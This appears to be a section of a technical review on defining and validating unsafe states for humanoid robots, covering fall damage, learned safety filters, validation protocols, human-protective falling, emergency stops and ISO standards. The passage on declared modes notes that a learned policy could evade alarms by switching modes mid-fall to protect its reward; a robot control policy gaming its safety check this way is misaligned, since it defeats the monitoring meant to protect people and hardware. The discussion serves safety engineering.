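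Larger robots differ in how often falls damage them. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) records 38 falls by a lightweight robot with no arms, on surfaces including concrete and unpaved roads. Only two hardware failures occurred, both due to loose screws and glue, and the robot was usually running again within five seconds. The unpadded 42 kg humanoid that Wang and colleagues tested broke within three falls. Treating every fall as damage would therefore be mostly wrong for the lightweight robot, though nearly right for the 42 kg one.

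Wang and colleagues came closer than most to measuring loads and damage together. Padding cut the area of their robot's surface exposed to more than 10 megapascals from 675 to 143 square centimetres, and the padded robot kept working. However, 10 megapascals is the lowest pressure their measuring film could record, not a breaking point. They compared simulated impacts with scrapped robots by the location of the damage, and gave no figure for how well the two agreed.

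There appears to be little published evidence of this kind. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes how breakdowns, scarce spare parts and long repairs hold back humanoid research, but doesn't count them. *SafeFall* measured its reduction in damage mostly in simulation. None of these works compares the loads measured in a series of falls with a part-by-part inspection of the robot afterwards, which an engineer would need to set a limit. Laboratories that repair humanoids could probably supply much of this information by publishing their repair logs.

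### Learning the unsafe set from labelled examples

Engineers can collect examples of safe and unsafe states and train a network to tell them apart, instead of choosing limits. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) did this for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as spilling a bag of sweets.

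The *latent safety filter* uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states are failures. The system then estimates the safety value by predicting the results of different actions, so it can also detect irrecoverable states.

The filter's accuracy was measured on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The table compares the filter with a version that was given the car's exact position. The two error rates are calculated from the reported counts.

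| | Unsafe states missed | False alarm rate | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent safety filter, using images | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.984 |
| Version using the exact state | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.987 |

The F1 score combines both kinds of error into one number, where 1 is perfect. The filter that used images scored slightly lower but missed far fewer dangerous states, so choosing by F1 score alone would mean picking the version more likely to let the car crash.

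A program used the car's exact position to label its images, so these figures don't show how well the method works with human labels. For a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, the researchers labelled the spills by hand and reported outcomes instead of classification accuracy. A poorly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four lifts, a single sweet fell out.

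Nakamura and colleagues leave the effect of classifier errors to future work, but wrong labels should affect a filter much as wrong brake settings affected the cart on a track. The filter will intervene too late if people label too few positions as unsafe, and it will slow the cart needlessly if they label too many.

Labeling errors that all go the same way are probably worse than random ones, because a network can average out some random mistakes. Errors in labels for robot damage are likely to go mostly one way. Someone watching a video of a fall can see a cracked shell but not a chipped gear tooth, so they would label many damaging falls as safe. If the same person labels the test examples, the classifier could score 100% while missing every fall that damaged only the gears.

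The world model can also introduce errors, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that they can carry over into the safety value. Nakamura and colleagues saw this when they trained the car's world model only on driving straight and turning left. The filter then treated states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

### What the robot's sensors can reveal

A definition can refer to physical quantities that a robot's sensors don't reveal, and the robot can't act on those. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated two ways this can cause problems on a real robot arm.

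An *estimation gap* means the robot can't tell whether it is in an unsafe state now. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72 °C. With only an ordinary camera, the safety filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, the filter never failed.

A *prediction gap* means the robot can recognise a failure after it happens but can't predict it. In one experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, the model made that error only once.

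Ordinary accuracy figures can hide these gaps. A simple classifier using camera images was right about the wax 87% of the time, but most of the examples were safe. Kim and colleagues estimate that the camera images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while infrared images removed 80%. A humanoid has an estimation gap if it can't measure the wear on its knee gears, and a prediction gap if it can't tell whether a door has a heavy spring until it pulls the handle.

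Sensors can also be wrong. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed runs, ten of which ended in falls. Wrong readings from force sensors led to six of the falls, and drift in the robot's estimate of its own state led to two more. A fall detector that relied on the same readings could have failed during those falls.

### How much normal work the definition rules out

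A definition that treats every state as unsafe never misses damage, so checking a definition also requires counting the harmless movements it forbids. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure called the *overlap* in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They sort recorded movements into groups of movements that look similar to a safety filter. If a group contains even one unsafe movement, a filter that makes one decision per group must block the whole group to stop it. The overlap is the share of safe movements that fall in groups containing an unsafe one.

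Suppose a team records 1,000 safe movements by the humanoid and groups them only by torso tilt and trunk height. If 80 of them are deep crouches that fall in the same group as a collapse, the overlap is 8%. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter limited to these groups can block every recorded unsafe movement without also blocking at least 8% of the safe ones. Changing the alarm threshold can't help, but adding the trunk's downward speed might, because a crouch is usually slower than a collapse.

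The researchers used the measure to compare three kinds of latent safety filter on a visual navigation task. The filter that used a separate network trained only on the safety labels had the lowest overlap. It also blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. The result depends on how finely they group the movements, since the overlap is always zero if every movement has its own group. A team comparing two definitions should therefore fix the groups in advance.

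### Tasks that nobody considered

Good results on old tasks don't guarantee good results on new ones. Mootz and colleagues set their alarm threshold with *conformal calibration*, which uses known unsafe actions to limit the chance of accepting a new unsafe action. Limiting that chance to 1% requires at least 99 examples of unsafe actions. Collecting them is easy in a simulator but could mean breaking a real humanoid dozens of times. The guarantee also assumes that future unsafe actions resemble the examples, which may well be false for a new task.

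The filter for bags of sweets shows how this can happen. Nakamura and colleagues trained it on red Skittles bags, and it also prevented spills with green and purple ones and with a black cloth on the table, since changing the colour left the physics much the same. It failed with two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and so behaved differently.

Limits based on a robot's body should transfer better to new tasks. A new task is more likely to expose a missing limit than a flaw in an existing one. A definition written for walking, carrying boxes and opening doors might not limit the twisting force on a wrist, and nobody would notice until the robot had to use a screwdriver.

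### What no failures in 300 trials can prove

Suppose a team runs n independent trials in which every margin stays positive, and inspections find no damage. If the true chance of damage per trial is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p, which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without damage | Highest plausible rate of damage |
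| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even 300 trials without damage are consistent with a damage rate of about 1%. At that rate, a robot that does the equivalent of 200 trials a day could suffer two damaging events daily. Strauch and colleagues tried ten final poses on their real robot and saw no noticeable damage. If each pose counts as one independent trial, the damage rate could still be as high as 26%. Berkeley Humanoid had two failures in 38 falls, an observed rate of about 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.

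Independent trials are hard to achieve. Pushing one robot the same way 300 times mostly tests a single push, and wear from early falls makes later damage more likely. The trials need to vary as real use does, and preferably involve several robots.

### A validation protocol for the warehouse humanoid

The numbers in this protocol are suggestions, and a team should adjust them to the cost of its robot.

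1. Before testing, the team decides what counts as damage. This might include a cracked housing, a camera out of alignment or a joint with 20% more play than before.
2. The team breaks spare parts on a bench. It drops knees, hands and heads from increasing heights, in several orientations, with the motors on and off. Fast sensors record the loads, and a technician opens every gearbox afterwards. Half of the results set the limits and the other half test them. The limits fail if more than one test part in 20 breaks while its margin is positive.
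3. The team fixes the limits, along with the range of floors, pushes and payloads that they cover.
4. With the robot in a safety harness, the team pushes it and compares its warnings with motion capture. It then repeats the test with one force sensor deliberately reading 10% too low. The definition fails if a warning regularly comes too late for a recovery step.
5. A skilled operator controls the robot remotely for 20 hours as it walks, carries boxes and opens doors. The robot records alarms but doesn't act on them. The definition fails if it would have prevented any of the three jobs, or if it raises more than one false alarm an hour.
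6. Someone outside the team chooses five new jobs, such as kneeling to reach under a shelf, pushing a loaded trolley or climbing a step stool. The limits stay as they are. The definition fails if the robot suffers damage without an alarm, or if false alarms are more than twice as frequent as in the original jobs.
7. The team runs 300 varied trials across all eight jobs, using several robots. A technician checks the joints and cameras after each trial and takes some joints apart after every 50. The definition fails if any damage occurs while every margin is positive.
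8. A second team tries to damage the robot without triggering the definition.

The attack takes the most imagination, because the attackers look for damage that the unsafe set leaves out. In gameplay filters, by contrast, an adversary tries to push the robot into a fixed unsafe set. The attackers could knock the same shoulder gently several hundred times, or have the robot hold a heavy box until a motor overheats with its torque still within the limit. They could also make it kneel on a bolt, which concentrates an acceptable force on a very small area.

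Attackers can search for more ideas in simulation by rewarding a policy for causing damage while it keeps every margin positive. The simulator must calculate damage independently of the definition's margins, for example from a detailed model of stress in the gears. Otherwise the search would find nothing, because every state the policy was allowed to visit would count as harmless. The attackers should try the most promising ideas on spare parts first, then on a robot that the team is willing to lose. After each successful attack, the team must add or tighten a limit, repeat the false alarm tests and run a fresh set of 300 trials.

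## When does the definition have to depend on the task or on people nearby?

Kneeling to reach under a shelf, one of the new jobs in the validation protocol, sets off the same false alarms about trunk height and floor contact as crawling. A robot rehearsing a fall for a film breaks all its posture limits. To allow these jobs, an engineer has to change the definition of an unsafe state, and some changes add much more knowledge of the task to it than others.

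### Limiting force instead of posture

Dropping the posture limits and keeping only limits on the loads that cause damage is the change that needs the least task knowledge. Suppose bench tests show that a humanoid's knee can take 1,500 N (an invented figure). A 35 kg humanoid kneeling still puts about 170 N on each knee, which gives a normalised margin of 0.89, so kneeling counts as safe without a task-specific exception. If a knee instead hits the floor with the 4,850 N of the earlier 5 ms stop, the margin is −2.2.

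The drawback, as with any contact condition, is less warning, but the robot can recover some of it by predicting the force from the speed at which each part approaches the floor. An effective mass of 5 kg that stops in 5 ms produces an average force of 1,000 N for every metre per second of speed. A limit of 1,500 N therefore corresponds to a landing speed of 1.5 m/s if it is a limit for the average force, or about 1 m/s if it applies to the peak force and the force follows half a sine wave. A humanoid that lowers itself to its knees at 0.2 m/s is well within either limit. A state is then irrecoverable if every available action ends with some part landing too fast. This separates lying down from falling over, which posture limits can't do.

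Leaning on a wall takes some knowledge of the surroundings. A 50 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.15 m in front of its toes would normally topple forwards. If it puts its hands on a wall 1.1 m above the floor, it stays up as long as the wall pushes back with

50 × 9.81 × 0.15 / 1.1 ≈ 67 N

The robot's arms must be able to push that hard, and its feet must grip well enough not to slide backwards. The wall also has to hold, whereas an unlatched door would swing open. So the robot needs information about the surface it is leaning on, but not about its reason for leaning.

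### Declared modes

Posture limits give early warning, so an engineer may prefer to keep several sets and switch between them. Each set belongs to a *mode*, a declared way of holding the body. The limits in this table are invented.

| Mode | Largest trunk tilt | Lowest trunk height | Parts that may carry weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | 45° | 0.4 m | Feet |
| Kneeling | 60° | 0.25 m | Feet, knees, shins, hands |
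| Crawling | 110° | 0.2 m | Feet, knees, shins, hands |
| Lying down | None | None | Everything except the head |

Limits on joint angle, torque and impact apply in every mode.

The task policy, or a planner above it, selects the mode, so the definition uses some task knowledge, but only one label from a short list. The same kneeling mode would work for reaching under a shelf, laying tiles or picking up a screw. Ha and colleagues used a crude version of this idea when they suspended Minitaur's tilt limit while a routine stood the robot back up.

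The main weakness is that a policy could avoid an alarm by declaring a different mode. A humanoid that has tripped could switch to crawling mode halfway to the floor, and its tilt and height would count as safe again. A policy might well learn to do this if alarms reduced its reward. One remedy is an entry condition that depends only on the robot's physical state. For example, the robot may leave standing mode only if it is moving slower than 0.3 m/s and its capture point is inside its support area. A tripping robot would usually fail this test. Modes also require more testing, since four modes have up to 12 possible changes between them.

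Engineers could instead write an exemption for each job, such as ignoring knee contact while the robot lays tiles. This is the weakest option, because it again requires a separate list of rules for every job. It seems better to apply load limits all the time and add modes that give earlier warning. During a deliberate fall, only the load limits would apply.

### A humanoid that falls to protect someone

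A robot should sometimes fall to protect someone nearby. In *FAITH*, researchers at MIT and Amazon trained a simulated Unitree G1 to stay out of protected regions, which represent the space people occupy. Each region covers an area of floor and extends upwards without limit. The researchers covered the robot's 31 links with points and defined harm as the depth of the point furthest inside a region. Harm is negative while the whole robot is outside, so reversing its sign gives a safety margin.

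This definition doesn't include tilt, trunk height or torque. According to a footnote, safety here means protecting humans, "so falling is not unsafe". Most of the definitions described so far would classify the same humanoid as unsafe if it were lying on the floor.

The method has two aims. If the robot can avoid the region, it should earn as much reward as possible without entering. If it can't, it should go in as little as possible. A single safety filter handles both cases. It is a neural network that adjusts each action the task policy proposes, and its training minimises

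‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ[Q(s, a) + δ]₊

Here a is the adjusted action, Q predicts the greatest harm from now on if the robot takes that action in state s, and δ is a small margin. When some action is safe, the filter makes the smallest change that brings the second term to zero. When no action is safe, the second term stays positive, and its large weight λ makes the filter choose roughly the least harmful action, without switching to a separate emergency controller.

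The researchers checked this on a problem with the same limits as the earlier cart (1 m of track on either side and 1 m/s² of acceleration), but with a reward for approaching a point 2 m out. The filter kept the cart on the track from every recoverable starting state and braked immediately from the irrecoverable ones. With a quarter of the chosen λ, the cart stayed safe in only 0.01% of runs that began in recoverable states. Someone must therefore still set this weight high enough, although halving or doubling the chosen value made little difference to the safety rate.

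The humanoid had two tasks. In the first, it started from rest outside the regions and had to avoid them while following walking commands. The second added a push at the start of each run. The researchers compared FAITH with a simpler filter that treats the robot as a point that can move at any commanded velocity. The table gives results over 4,096 simulated runs, where return means total reward.

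| | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simple filter, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Simple filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and had about two unsafe runs. The looser simple filter earned almost the same return but had about 12 unsafe runs.

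The results with pushes are less clear. FAITH beat the strictest simple filter by 0.93 percentage points, or about 38 runs, which could be chance, and its return was about a third lower. The researchers attribute the lower return to the robot giving up its balance to keep clear of the region. In runs where every method entered the region, FAITH went in the least on average (0.153, against 0.165 for the best simple filter), but individual runs varied by more than that.

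The G1 also protects itself as it falls, because its task reward penalizes contact forces. The penalty has higher weights for the head and hands than for the torso, similar to the fragile-part weights in *SafeFall*. The robot's own safety is therefore traded off against walking within the task reward, while the person's safety is handled outside it.

A real G1, tested with boxes in place of a person, recovered from a lighter push and stayed clear of the boxes. After a stronger push, it fell away from them onto its legs and torso. These were demonstrations, and the paper reports no success rate. It also notes that the learned filter has no formal guarantee and that the measure of harm leaves out the severity of an impact and any injury, so a hand that drifts 10 cm into the region counts as worse than a shoulder that crashes 5 cm into it at full speed.

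### Ranking the constraints

*FAITH* ranks protecting people above the task. Ranking can also settle conflicts between a person's safety and a robot's, and it differs from taking the smallest margin. Suppose a humanoid has been pushed and has three options, with invented margins.

| Response | Person's margin | Robot's margin | Smaller margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step into the person and stay upright | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
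| Fall away and land on the hands | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Fall away and land on the hip | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Taking the smallest margin works well for deciding whether a state is unsafe, as all three outcomes are, but it is a poor way to choose among them. A controller that maximised the smallest margin would step into the person, because it would treat exceeding a person's limit by 20% as better than exceeding the robot's by 50%.

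A ranked controller first keeps only the options in which the person's margin is zero or more, then picks the one with the best margin for the robot, so here the robot falls on its hip. The task reward would matter only if several options were equally good for both the person and the robot. If every option harmed the person, the controller would keep those that came close to the least possible harm and choose among them in the same way.

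The cut-off at zero keeps the robot from damaging itself when the person is already safe. Without it, a controller that always maximised the person's margin would make the robot land on its hands and wreck them to raise that margin from 0.2 to 0.3. With noisy estimates, the robot might even throw itself to the floor over a difference too small to measure.

Ranking what to protect still requires the robot to detect people reliably, since a robot that mistakes a coat on a hook for a person could break its own hip to protect the coat. The order also comes from human values rather than the robot's design. Putting people above machines is easy to justify, but whether the robot's hand should rank above the box it is carrying depends on the box's contents.

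### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An arm bolted to a table has a simple safe state. When someone cuts its power, its brakes engage and it stays where it is. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

Safety engineers call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest. Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its Digit humanoid in March 2025. After someone presses the emergency switch, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

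The safe state of a balancing robot is therefore a posture it has to reach, much like the stable stance in Nguyen and colleagues' gameplay filter. The robot can't always reach it in time. For example, a humanoid in mid-stride with a heavy box first has to put its foot down.

Agility's next model, Digit 5, responds to people by lowering itself. Earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, but Digit 5 is meant to work near people without them (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). The company describes the robot's three responses as "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Pearl, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, 2026). In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (described in Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches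 in Fear*, 2026).

The standing humanoid from the toppling example can stop without taking a step when moving at up to about 0.37 m/s. If kneeling lowers its centre of mass from 0.7 m to 0.4 m and doubles the distance from its centre of mass to the edge of the support area to 0.20 m, that limit rises to about 1 m/s. A fall from kneeling would also release 43% less energy, and the robot's head would hit the floor closer to its base.

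Getting down takes time, though. Suppose a robot needs 1.5 seconds to kneel and could hit anyone within 1.5 m if it toppled. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m while it kneels, so the robot has to start kneeling when the person is at least 3.9 m away. If the person appears from behind a shelf 2 m away, the robot can't kneel in time and can only try to back off or stand still without falling.

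With these numbers, the definition depends on people nearby. Standing upright is unsafe if a person is within 1.5 m, and irrecoverable if someone is approaching from less than 3.9 m away and the robot can't retreat. In an empty aisle, the same posture is safe. A minimum trunk height would therefore forbid kneeling, the safer posture near a person, so the robot would need a kneeling mode that a nearby person triggers.

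A promotional video doesn't show how often Digit 5 fails to notice someone or falls while getting down. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes another safeguard, a hand-held device that lets a supervisor stop the robot. For a robot that balances, this device would also have to trigger a controlled stop instead of cutting the power. Koetsier gives 2027 as the shipping date.

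### What the safety standards cover

Standards divide the problem roughly between body and task. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both last revised in 2025. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot itself, such as its emergency stop and the reliability of its safety functions. Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot together with its tool, its workpiece and the space around it. The company that installs the robot has to assess the risks of the whole application, including how hard the robot may touch a person.

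Each application needs its own assessment because the same arm, moving at the same speed, might be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife. A body-based definition can contribute a lot to Part 1 but can't replace Part 2.

ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is a separate draft standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. By mid-2026 the standard was a committee draft, which experts can still change substantially. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, still judged the rules for humanoids working without fences to be far from ready in October 2026.

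| Standard | Robots covered | Status | What it assesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published | The robot in Part 1, the application in Part 2 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, widening to service robots | 2014 edition published, revision in draft | The robot in its intended use |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in mid-2026 | The robot |

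ISO 25785-1 has the subtitle "Robots", which suggests that the application will need separate treatment. ISO plans this split for industrial mobile robots that don't balance actively, with one part of the standard for the robot and a later part for integrating it into an application.

Some of the draft's exclusions also depend on the task. As listed by DIN, the German standards body, the draft excludes extreme climates and vertical surfaces, which are ordinary limits on an operational design domain. It also excludes hazards from loads such as molten metal and acid. A bucket of acid may weigh the same as a bucket of water and put the same torque on every joint, so telling them apart requires knowing the task.

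ISO 13482 applies to robots used outside industry. It requires the manufacturer to assess and reduce the risks of the robot's intended use, and the hazards it covers include instability. *Safety requirements for service robots* (ISO, 2024) is a revision of the 2014 edition. Its public enquiry closed in November 2024, but one standards catalogue still lists it as unpublished while giving a publication date of March 2026.

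These assessments suit a robot with one or two fixed jobs. If a humanoid carries boxes, cleans and takes new spoken instructions at any time, somebody would have to assess each application or set limits strict enough for all of them. Such limits could be very restrictive, because they would have to account for the most dangerous tool the robot might pick up.

### Carrying a safety method to another body

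A definition that doesn't depend on the task can still depend on the robot. Two projects from 2026 tried to reuse a safety method on different robots, and both studied arms avoiding obstacles.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained one safety filter for several two-armed robots. The margin is the shortest distance between the obstacle and the robot, including anything the robot is holding. This formula is the same for every robot, but the robots' shapes differ, so the same hand movement can be safe for one arm and swing another arm's elbow into the obstacle. The filter therefore receives the position, orientation and velocity of every link, along with camera images, and corrects joint angles instead of hand positions.

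Tabbara and colleagues simulated five robots doing five tasks, such as stacking bowls, with a drink carton in the way of the planned movement. They trained the filter on four robots and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each robot had been left out once. The table shows the percentage of runs with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and others | Filter trained only on other robots |
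| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |

Some of what the filter learned carried over to new robots. The Franka-Panda has seven joints per arm and the other robots have six, but a filter that had never trained on a seven-joint arm still reduced the Panda's collisions slightly. Piper, however, collided more often with the filter. Training on four robots instead of one lowered the collision rate on unfamiliar robots from 54.4% to 49.8%. A robot that collides in half of its runs isn't safe, but training on a wider variety of robots might help further.

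Two design details could limit the results. The discount factor was 0.9 with 25 control steps a second, so the filter gives little weight to collisions more than about half a second ahead. One full calculation also took 73 ms, longer than the 40 ms between control steps, so the filter can run in a simulator that pauses for each calculation but is too slow for a moving arm.

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, carried over the procedure instead of a trained network. Before each movement, their program works out a safe region for the particular robot:

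1. It samples 1,024 combinations of joint angles near the current ones.
2. It uses a simulator with the robot's exact shape to find which of them would hit an obstacle or another part of the robot.
3. It cuts the colliding combinations out of the region and samples again, until a statistical test passes.
4. It shortens the proposed movement, if necessary, so that it stays inside the region.

With the chosen settings, a region that passes the test has at most a 0.5% chance of being more than 2% unsafe by volume. If no region passes in time, the arm moves towards the middle of the best one found, away from nearby obstacles. For a new robot, an engineer supplies a description of its shape and movement limits, and no training is needed.

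In simulation, a Franka Panda arm picked a can out of a cluttered bin. Without protection, it succeeded in 73.3% of runs and was in collision for 31.3% of all time steps. With X-Safe, it succeeded in 66.4% of runs and was in collision for 0.04% of time steps. An earlier method reduced collisions to 0.8% of time steps, but the arm succeeded in only 53.2% of runs.

Beaudin and colleagues also tested a real xArm7 with an obstacle in its path. The arm hit something in all 25 unprotected runs and in none of the 25 protected runs. With protection, the success rate fell from 52% to 44%, and successful runs took almost twice as long. Zero collisions in 25 runs is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 11%.

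X-Safe seems better suited to applying a definition of safety to a different robot, because it recalculates the boundary from each robot's own geometry. But neither method has been shown to work for the ways a balancing robot can fail. All of these arms have a fixed base and can't topple, and X-Safe checks only whether a set of joint angles causes a collision. A check for toppling would also have to account for velocity and what the robot could do next. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people and spilled liquids to future work.

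### Dangers that the body doesn't reveal

Even a perfect filter for collisions, falls and joint loads would allow a robot to hand peanuts to someone with an allergy, because the movement is gentle and nothing breaks. Sinha and colleagues call preventing this kind of harm *semantic safety*, because it depends on what objects and situations mean. Their other examples include giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and mixing bleach with ammonia when asked to clean a kitchen.

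Sinha and colleagues argue that generalist robots, which take open-ended instructions, need a definition that depends on the task and on people nearby. A robot that only stacks crates will never handle bleach, so its designers can leave bleach out of the definition. The designers of a household robot can't list every harmful combination of object, person and time in advance. The margins used for physical safety also can't be calculated until someone writes down the robot's state, which is hard to do when it includes allergies and maintenance schedules as well as joint angles.

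Sinha and colleagues describe physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum. Semantic dangers depend more on context, and the harm often comes later. An overloaded gear tooth can break within milliseconds, regardless of who is in the room. A blanket that a robot leaves on a space heater may not catch fire until the robot has gone to another floor. Many dangers lie in between. When a robot carries a knife past a child, for example, the safe distance and speed depend on what it is carrying and whom it is passing. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one set of methods can cover the whole range.

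Body-based limits are still useful when a robot also has semantic judgement. A model that can recognize kitchen hazards may react too slowly to a stumble, and it can misinterpret a scene. A filter that limits joint torque or landing speed still works when the robot has misinterpreted its instructions, though it protects only against the harms it measures.

A semantic model and a filter can also work together. The model could detect that a child has entered the kitchen, switch the robot to lower limits on speed and contact force, and block it from picking up the knife. The filter would enforce the speed and force limits many times a second. If the model failed to detect the child, the robot would keep its ordinary limits, which would still protect its knees but might not protect the child.
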